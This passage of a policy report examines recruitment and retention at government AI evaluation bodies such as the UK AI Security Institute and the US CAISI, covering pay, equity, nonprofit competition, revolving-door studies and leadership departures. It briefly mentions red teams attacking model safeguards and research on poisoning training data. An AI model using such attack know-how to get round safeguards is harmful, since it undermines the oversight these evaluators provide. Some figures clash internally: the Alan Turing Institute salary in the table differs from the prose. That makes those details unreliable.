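According to Gordon and Ward Neiman, states that opposed general rehiring in 2023 worried that it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Former staff come from the countries that held posts in the past, so if those countries had more than their share, rehiring would tend to preserve the imbalance. They also pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors, who seemed to have the strongest claim to an exception.

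Twenty posts held for seven years each produce about three openings a year, so first-time applicants could lose no more than that under the 2025 exception. That is a small number, but in a small organisation it may still matter to a country that has nobody on the staff. A government can also learn the most about how inspections work from its nationals in senior specialist posts, who take that knowledge home when they leave.

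The convention makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in employing staff, while calling for "due regard" to recruiting from a wide range of countries. A state would therefore have difficulty defending the service limit if the limit plainly made inspections worse. So the dispute is about whether a returning specialist is better than the best new applicant, and both sides can more easily keep their positions because no results on rehiring have been published.

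Some of the disagreement is about the pool of applicants rather than the limit. The states have asked the Director-General to keep up training for potential inspectors from countries with little or no chemical industry, including through the OPCW's Associate Programme. If this training produced enough qualified candidates, the OPCW would have less need to rehire. But that takes years, and a chemistry degree with some industrial training does not provide experience with chemical weapons.

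The 2025 decision partly addressed the objections. Former staff must compete with other applicants, can return only once and cannot have their second term extended. The Director-General must also report each year on whether the change affects recruitment from a wide range of countries and the balance between men and women. The states had already adopted an action plan on geographical representation on the same day as the 2023 amendment. These safeguards may have persuaded some of the earlier opponents.

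### The reviews due in 2026 and 2027

The rehiring of inspectors came up for review at the Conference's 31st session, which opened in The Hague on 23 November 2026. The three-year trial of contract extensions ended that week. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* listed the 2027 budget, Executive Council elections and international cooperation among the week's business, but did not mention either review. The session was Sabrina Dallafior's first annual conference as Director-General. Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took office in July and now decides how widely to use the exceptions.

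Missing a review would not necessarily stop the rehiring of inspectors. In 2019 the states planned to review the practice in 2021, but they did not renew it until November 2022. The Executive Council is due to evaluate the wider exception, which covers the rehiring of former staff, in 2027. By then nobody rehired under the wider exception will have served more than about two and a half years of a second term, so the Council will have to judge it mainly on who was appointed and how many people from under-represented countries applied.

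## Competition for AI evaluators from companies and nonprofits

For AI evaluation bodies, outside job offers are probably a bigger problem than service limits. A nuclear inspector may find better pay at a nuclear company, but an AI developer can offer an evaluator several times what a government pays. In 2026, well-funded nonprofits and new auditing rules increased demand for the same people.

### What governments pay

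*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute (AISI) job advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, seeks people to attack AI models' safeguards. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. AISI also pays 28.97% of the salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension. At the highest level, this adds about £21,600 a year, or 15% of salary and allowance combined.

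CAISI's pay range starts higher but has a similar maximum. *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a February 2026 notice from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice for an AI research scientist from two months earlier, had almost the same range. The table converts the dollar figures at the exchange rate in the New York Times report on AISI.

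| Post | Date of notice | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Level 3 (lowest) | 2026 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AISI, Level 5 | 2026 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| AISI, Level 7 (highest) | 2026 | £145,000 |
| CAISI, testing of leading models | February 2026 | £91,000–£147,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, team leader | June 2026 | £70,179–£85,000 |

The last row gives a British benchmark from outside the civil service, a post advertised at £45,505 to £51,465 by the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Applicants had to be eligible for the government's strictest vetting. AISI can therefore offer higher pay than other public research employers in Britain. The EU's AI Office has less freedom over pay because the European Commission uses scales that apply across the EU's institutions.

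AISI's maximum has also stayed the same while ordinary salaries have risen. An earlier notice, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed the same £145,000 maximum with an ordinary salary of £68,770, compared with £74,605 now. The allowance fell by as much as the salary rose, so the most senior researchers gained only a slightly larger pension.

### What an evaluator gives up

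Many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, much of whose value was probably in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Companies tend to hand over shares in stages, often across four years, and employees who leave early lose the rest. Equity therefore helps developers recruit and keep staff.

Suppose a mid-career evaluator in the middle of AISI's Level 5 earns £110,000 a year and turns down a company offer of a £250,000 annual salary plus shares worth £1.6 million over four years. The company's figures are assumptions, chosen to give a package in the low millions. Over four years, the evaluator gives up £560,000 in salary and £1.6 million in shares, while AISI's pension contributions offset about £71,000. The net loss is about £2.1 million before tax, about three-quarters of it in shares, leaving aside promotions and any company pension.

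The salary gap is fairly certain, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth. The evaluator has given up about £490,000 if they become worthless and about £5.3 million if they triple in value. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. The company's value would then have risen 225-fold, although early shareholders gained less if it issued new shares. A recruit who joins at $900 billion cannot expect a similar gain, because another such rise would value the company at more than $200 trillion.

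Governments could not match these offers without much larger budgets. Matching the example offer for 100 technical staff would cost AISI about £52 million a year on top of their present pay, and its whole budget is £66 million. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay about 50 people its top advertised salary, with nothing left for computing or offices.

### What makes up for lower pay

Access to models is probably the benefit of working at AISI that companies would find hardest to match. AISI's researchers work with several developers' models before release, while a developer's employees mainly see their own company's. An evaluator at AISI can therefore learn whether a weakness is specific to one model or common to all of them.

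AISI also offers staff influence on policy, with "direct lines" to the Prime Minister's office, and the chance to do research without pressure to support a product. Its misuse team has published a new automated method for attacking safeguards and work on "poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Publications matter to researchers who may later want a university post or a job at a company. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

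Others work at AISI mainly for the mission. Some staff described their work to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave after a few years. If so, a sense of duty may help AISI more with recruiting people than with keeping them. The work also makes staff more attractive to other employers, because they publish, learn about several companies' models and get to know those companies' safety teams.

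### Vetting, slow hiring and politics

Recruits to AISI may go through six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and then need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before they can start. AISI can consider applicants of any nationality. However, the earlier notice on IT Jobs Watch required a higher clearance that depends on having lived in the UK for at least two years, which would rule out most people moving straight from San Francisco.

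CAISI's conditions are stricter. Its research scientist post was open only to US citizens. For a 2026 post studying how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, NIST required applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance. It also asked for a drug test and a yearly financial disclosure. A recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest.

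NIST used a faster hiring procedure for that post because of what it called a "severe shortage of candidates", yet the clearance requirement excluded nearly everyone who had learned the subject at an AI company. These evaluators are vetted because they handle classified intelligence and methods of attack, but vetting delays job offers, and a good candidate with two offers may accept the one that arrives first.

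Developers also have more computing power. AISI advertises "ample compute", which may well be enough for testing finished models, but researchers who want to study how a danger develops during a leading model's training can do so only at an organisation that trains such models.

Political uncertainty is now a serious disadvantage for CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and his predecessor had lasted only days. By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into White House offices, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

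*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without publication, researchers lose one of the main reasons to accept lower pay. Critics also feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

Some people quoted in that report thought being closer to the White House could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress could also make the center more secure. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, candidates have to consider whether the job will exist in the same form in two years.

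### Nonprofits as competitors

Nonprofits can offer a mission and freedom to publish without government vetting or political interference. Some can now also pay well. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Resolution works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and hires the same kinds of research scientists and engineers as AISI.

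Resolution is guaranteed $108 million of its grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. The guaranteed amount exceeds ten years of CAISI's budget. Resolution described its pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but will not match the equity that leading developers offer.

AISI staff may find a nonprofit's offer harder to refuse than a developer's. Many of them have already turned down company shares, so money was evidently not their only consideration. A nonprofit that matched the company salary in the earlier example, but offered no shares, would leave the evaluator about £490,000 better off over four years without requiring a change of mission.

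Nonprofits can also move quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the application window alone for CAISI's research scientist notice lasted 25 days. Resolution expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market listing. If that happens, rising developer share prices will also help to pay for nonprofits that compete with government evaluators for staff.

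### New demand for evaluators and auditors

New commitments and laws are creating more jobs for people who can test AI models. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California will have a registry of auditors. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it needs staff who can test a model and defend the result against a company's lawyers.

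Demand for independent testing may grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. This is overstated, since AISI and CAISI also test models. But carrying out a proposal to accredit and fund independent evaluators would require many more of them than governments now employ.

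Companies also want people who understand the rules. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators, on average, after the regulations on them became substantially stricter (by one standard deviation). The firms tended to recruit from the agencies that regulated them most. If AI companies do the same, each new duty they face will increase demand for the officials who enforce it.

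An evaluator who leaves a government body for a private auditor or an embedded team may keep testing the same models for dangers, with better access than before. However, who pays for the work can affect what evaluators report, as it did for the factory auditors, who reported fewer violations when the factory paid them. An evaluator who moves to alignment research may do equally valuable work but no longer checks developers' claims.

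### Leniency towards future employers

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an oversight body and the organisations it oversees. It can affect findings even before anyone leaves. Staff who hope to work for a company may avoid offending it. But if companies want to hire the most skilled people, the same hope gives staff a reason to do better work. Studies from other fields have found both effects.

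The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyses just over one million decisions from 2001 to 2015. Within each specialised unit, the office allocates applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from a favoured firm.

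Patent examiners who later left for a law firm granted that firm's applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than other firms' applications, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower estimate compares how each examiner treated different firms and adjusts for some firms winning more patents from all examiners.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who left to join a firm had been about five percentage points more likely to approve applications from other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They studied firms that an examiner might have hoped to join but did not, because an examiner might have approved strong applications from the future employer and only then wanted to work there. The examiners who left also favoured firms near the university they had attended, which they had chosen before they saw any applications. Colleagues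 who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near their old universities.

The timing and quality of the patents also fit with leniency. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the inventions were less important. Tabakovic and Wollmann pointed out that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

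Credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, show a smaller bias of the same kind. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put that bias at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

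### Evidence that job prospects improve the work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues companies for misleading investors, and its lawyers often leave to defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers joined private law firms. The study found that the lawyers who left were, on the whole, no softer on companies than those who stayed.

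The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC lawyer charged the company's chief executive. They could not use the share of cases won, because the SEC settles 93% of them. Lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases were tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work, rather than one at the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

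The results held when deHaan and colleagues allowed for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that the best lawyers get the best jobs and would have been tough anyway. But some outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped an investigation before that point, and the SEC does not release data on those decisions. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

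*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that the same job market encouraged both accuracy and favouritism among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. The study linked the careers of 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of complex securities from 2000 to 2009. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the original analyst could not hide a mistake. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's.

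Moody's analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to get a job at a bank. Kempf then tested whether the prospect of such a job made analysts more accurate. The test used changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. Accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when the likelihood of being hired rose by one standard deviation.

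A generous rating on a bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, but general optimism did not improve an analyst's chances of a job at a bank. An analyst who wanted to work at a particular bank therefore had a reason to rate that bank's deals leniently and other deals accurately.

### How this might apply to AI evaluators

The strength of each incentive probably depends on how easily others can check the work. Moody's later corrections exposed inaccurate ratings. At the patent office, supervisors mostly approved junior examiners' decisions without close review, so a generous decision carried little risk.

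Some AI evaluation results are easy to check, and others are not. When an evaluator breaks a model's safeguards, the developer can repeat the attack to confirm that it works. Developers also want to hire people who can find such weaknesses before outsiders do, so the hope of an industry job could make a red team more determined. But when an evaluator finds nothing, nobody can easily check whether they tried hard enough, because a red team that gave up too early looks as conscientious as one that had nothing to find.

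There are also only a few leading developers, so an evaluator who wants to join one has probably tested its models. Suppose an evaluator used to find the same number of weaknesses in each of four developers' models. She now finds 10% more in three of them, but 10% fewer in the fourth, where she hopes to work. Her total rises by 5%, so the body would look more effective even though its testing of the fourth developer got worse, and a dangerous model from that developer would be more likely to pass.

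The pay gap in AI is much larger than at the patent office. Examiners with two years' service earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while patent lawyers start at up to $160,000. A multimillion-dollar package could strengthen AI evaluators' incentives both to show skill and to do favours. No study has yet measured either effect among them.

### Movement from companies into government

The movement of staff between AI companies and government also brings in people whom a government could not train itself. AISI's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Recruits who have helped train leading models know things that developers do not tell AISI and can recognise problems that others would miss, though there are limits on what they may disclose about a former employer.

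Such recruits might also be too sympathetic to their old colleagues. But in the SEC study's smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers from private firms were neither systematically tougher nor softer than the others. The sample is too small to rule out a modest bias, and it did not include people who still owned shares in a defendant.

Former AI company staff have a more direct conflict of interest if they keep shares in a developer, because they could lose money by reporting a serious danger in its models. Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of AISI and now its chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". CAISI's financial disclosures can reveal such holdings, but requiring recruits to sell them would add to what they give up by entering government.

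Restrictions on leaving can also deter people from joining. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency among patent examiners, but warned that barring them from the private jobs that suit them best could discourage talented people from working at the patent office. Kempf argued that if a regulator restricts such moves, barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than a general ban. In AI evaluation, even that narrower ban could cover nearly every leading developer, since the same small team may test all their models.

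## Departures from government AI evaluation bodies since 2023

AISI and CAISI have both lost well-known people since their founding in 2023. Neither seems to publish figures on staff turnover or length of service, so the public record consists of official announcements, news reports and accounts by former staff. These sources cover directors far better than the people who run the tests.

The table lists the directors and acting directors whom these sources name.

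| Body | Director | In post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to 2025 | Promotion in the parent department |
| AISI | Adam Beaumont (interim) | September 2025 to August 2026 | Return to the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| AISI | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 | |
| CAISI | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Departure, no reason reported |
| CAISI | Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Removal |
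| CAISI | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resignation |
| CAISI | Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | |

### Founders and directors of the UK institute

Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's founding members, left the civil service in 2024 after two years. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported his announcement, in which he gave no reason, named no new employer, and said only that he would keep working on progress in AI. He was a policy adviser, although Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also praised him as a technical expert.

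Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in August 2025. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists AISI among his responsibilities there, so he continued to oversee the institute. Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director the next month, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He also stayed in government when he left AISI.

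UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported de Zoete's appointment in August, after the government had abolished the department that founded AISI. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, had helped set up the institute. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported that he had returned to government in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment.

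Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN also presented him as a newcomer from other parts of government. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and most recently led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams. His promotion kept his knowledge in the institute, but those teams presumably needed a new leader.

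Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer when the government also made her the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in August 2025, and she then split her time between the two jobs, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). A year later she gave up both full-time roles because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

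A turnover rate would count Leung as leaving in September 2026, although AISI had lost part of her working week a year earlier. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister, but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on AISI's strategy for two years, left to become the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. The foundation says AISI grew from dozens to hundreds of staff while she was there, which is higher than the New York Times count of roughly 100.

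None of these people is known to have joined an AI company, even though companies can pay much more. But most were senior officials, and several had spent years in government. Higher pay may well attract a larger share of younger researchers, whose departures seldom make the news.

### A team that left for a nonprofit

Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and called AISI his favourite job to date. He planned to start an alignment research nonprofit, which became Resolution.

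Two of Resolution's other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers joined them. Irving's family reasons do not explain why his colleagues left. Resolution has researchers working remotely from London, so some of the team could change employer without moving. One exit may have prompted others, as in the contagion Hancock and colleagues described. The researchers may also have wanted to continue a shared project.

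Irving's account suggests that independence is another reason a nonprofit might attract AISI's researchers. Before he joined AISI, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. There he came to believe that independent research had far more scope than he had realised. He wrote that some of AISI's work is good because it happens in government, and some because AISI is an independent organisation full of talented people. Researchers who mainly value independence can also find it at a nonprofit.

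The move probably did more harm to AISI's long-term research than to its testing. Irving said that where developers already have defences, such as safeguards against misuse for biological weapons, AISI can focus on breaking them. Alignment research deals with dangers that may not have appeared yet, and experts disagree about how likely they are. AISI could therefore lose much of its alignment team and still find weaknesses in current chatbots, but fall behind on the problems it will need to test for later.

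Irving will be harder to replace than a specialist who worked with only one team. At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and the rest on broader advice, including on statistics and elicitation. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and 80% advising most of AISI's research teams. An adviser to many teams can notice when two of them are making the same mistake. When he announced that he was leaving, he was still looking for experienced people to "come and do my job", though he stayed on as an adviser.

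### Planned and actual dismissals at the US institute

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Insurance Journal (2025) credited her with overseeing the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but gave no reason for her departure. The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left a few weeks earlier to run a standards organisation. Fortune (2025) noted that the two departures left both bodies without a permanent head.

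Later that month, Axios's *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. The plan targeted probationary staff, who are typically in their first year or two. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so a large share of its employees could have been on probation. Axios described the institute as "gutted", while Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* said only that the institute's staff could face cuts.

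In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the planned number. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that NIST had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports the American semiconductor industry. Axios (2025) gave the same figures and reported that none of those dismissed were technical staff.

That leaves at most 31 people from the rest of NIST, which does far more than test AI. If Axios was right about technical staff, the institute lost none of its evaluators in this round. The count excludes people who resigned because they expected to lose their jobs, and nobody seems to have published a figure for those resignations.

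The planned number still influenced the debate. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), written after the plan became known but before NIST had carried out any of it, treated the 497 as roughly 500 AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 worked on semiconductor programmes, so even the full plan would have removed far fewer than 500 AI experts.

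Frazier's warning about recruitment holds up better. He thought AI experts who had considered working for the government might now reconsider because the jobs seemed insecure. A threat of dismissal can deter candidates even if the agency never carries it out. A candidate who read in February that NIST was about to dismiss all its probationary staff would have known that new recruits start on probation.

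### CAISI's leaders since April 2026

In 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that Lutnick was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new emphasis on innovation. In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to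 Anthropic.

On any of these accounts, the government gave up a leader with recent experience at two of the companies whose models CAISI tests. If the Post was right about the reason, the decision could also discourage other people who have worked at Anthropic from joining, including junior researchers with no interest in running the center. They would have to assume that their previous employer might count against them at any time.

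Chris Fall took over CAISI within days and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but the department had no permanent successor ready. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took on CAISI as well.

The department expected to name a new director within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later, the center still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

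CAISI's technical staff may have been more stable than its leadership. In July, Transformer wrote that the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "experienced departures", but did not say how many or from which jobs.

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House would take more people out of CAISI. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Channel NewsAsia reported that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

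Three people are a significant loss for a body of CAISI's size. Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. If AISI has between 100 and 200 people, CAISI has fewer than about 67, and three officials would be at least 4% of its staff and a much larger share of its senior staff. A turnover rate for federal employees would not include them, because they would still work for the government.

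### AISI's work after the departures

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept publishing through its changes of leadership. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, about four months after Ilott's move, with Irving, Leung and Burnikell among the contributors. In April 2026, under Beaumont, AISI turned around its work on Mythos in six days. In June it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask. The test covers speech as well as text in five languages. Ten days later AISI released parts of the software behind its evaluations.

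AISI also continued to test unreleased models after de Zoete took over. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

Publications are a slow indicator of lost skill. A report published in December may rest on tests from the summer, done partly by people who have since left. All of the examples above also date from before Leung stepped down, so they can't be used to judge how AISI manages without her. Testing speed would be a better measure, but AISI would have to publish how long it had access to each model and how many people worked on the test.

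AISI's output depends on its access to models as well as on its staff. The same LBC article mentioned a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. If so, AISI could not have found weaknesses in that model by testing it before release, however good its evaluators were. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Someone comparing the number of AISI's evaluations before and after the summer of 2026 could easily mistake a loss of access for a loss of skill.

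AISI has shown one small sign of administrative strain. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet his parliamentary committee. AISI changed directors during that time, but it was also summer, and Byrne did not suggest a cause. Whatever the cause, slow replies to Parliament are weak evidence about the quality of testing.

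AISI's workload is growing. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The passages from it in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* concern the limits of current safety techniques and the growing use of AI to build new models, and none mentions staffing.

Burnham responded by giving AISI more work. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The government is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. Unless AISI hires more people, its evaluators could have less time to test each model even if none of them leave.

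### CAISI's work after the departures

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments after White House officials, including Cairncross, told it in June 2026 to halt publication while the government implemented an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. A month earlier, the officials had told CAISI to withdraw an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Fall was still director when publication stopped, so his resignation cannot have caused the halt.

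CAISI was still testing leading models and doing research after the order, two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July. But without public reports, outsiders cannot compare the quality or number of its evaluations before and after Fall left. Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. The administration also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

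The documents that developers publish with their models provide some indirect evidence. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. This could mean that AISI's testing is better, which would be unsurprising given its larger staff and budget. But companies choose what to include, and US officials may want CAISI's findings kept secret. Comparing the two bodies also cannot show whether CAISI found more vulnerabilities before the departures than after them.

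Even a good evaluation may have little effect if officials ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government's export controls took the model offline. Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and cabinet members. Keeping every evaluator at CAISI would not have given the results more influence.

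### Why named exits do not reveal turnover

Five of the people named above left AISI outright: Rajkumar, Irving, Holness-Tofts, Pfau and Goebelbecker. With a staff of about 100, that is roughly 2% a year over a little more than two years. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because news reports rarely mention a software engineer who resigns, and even the public list of people who went to Resolution leaves some of AISI's researchers unnamed. Turnover at the IAEA also suggests a higher rate, since its inspectors leave at an estimated 4 to 9% a year even though AI companies are not trying to hire them.

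News reports of departures from AISI could increase without a rise in turnover, because AISI has grown so fast. At 15% turnover, a body with 40 staff loses six people a year, while one with 200 loses 30. Journalists also pay more attention to AI safety than they did in 2024, so they may now report an exit they would once have missed.

A new body can also expect a wave of departures when its first recruits finish the time they planned to stay. Kratsios told Congress that he wanted CAISI to hire talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Suppose a body hires 50 people in each of its first three years, and everyone stays for exactly two years, as they intended. Nobody leaves in the first two years, but 50 people leave in the third, when it has about 100 staff, so turnover jumps from zero to 50%.

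AISI and CAISI could resolve much of the uncertainty about departures by publishing how many people join and leave each year, in which kinds of job and after how long. The IAEA already publishes some of these figures for its professional staff. A very small body would have to use broad categories, because developers could work out from a detailed list which of its techniques' only specialist had left.

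Outsiders could roughly gauge departures from AISI by counting how many of the contributors named in its trends report appear again in the next edition. This would wrongly count people who had moved to other projects as leavers, but a sharp fall in returning names would still justify asking AISI for an explanation.

Information about departures from the EU's AI Office is even harder to find. Unfilled technical posts may matter more there than turnover, because the office needs to build a staff that can use its new enforcement powers. A post that was never filled could delay an investigation as much as an expert's resignation.

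Even an accurate turnover rate would not measure how well a body detects weaknesses in models. If AISI's red team finds fewer weaknesses in the next model, the team may have lost skilled people, or the developer may have improved the safeguards. Growth also makes the effect of departures harder to judge. Suppose a body of 40 fully proficient evaluators loses ten of them and hires 60 newcomers who are each 70% as proficient. Average proficiency falls to 80%, but the staff can now do the work of 72 fully proficient evaluators instead of 40. The body would probably find more weaknesses, yet it could miss one that only the ten who left knew how to look for.

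## Pay and contract measures to keep specialists

A public body that cannot match a company's offer can pay specialists more than other civil servants, pay some of them extra to stay, or improve their working conditions. The best records come from US agencies outside AI, and much of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Higher pay probably keeps some people, especially when the competing employer is another public body. But none of these agencies compared staff who got the extra money with similar staff who did not, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

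### Pay above the usual scale

Pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a technical allowance, which lets the institute exceed the usual civil service scale without changing it for everyone else. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its *Expression of Interest* notice places research posts outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff because the posts require deep expertise in AI safety.

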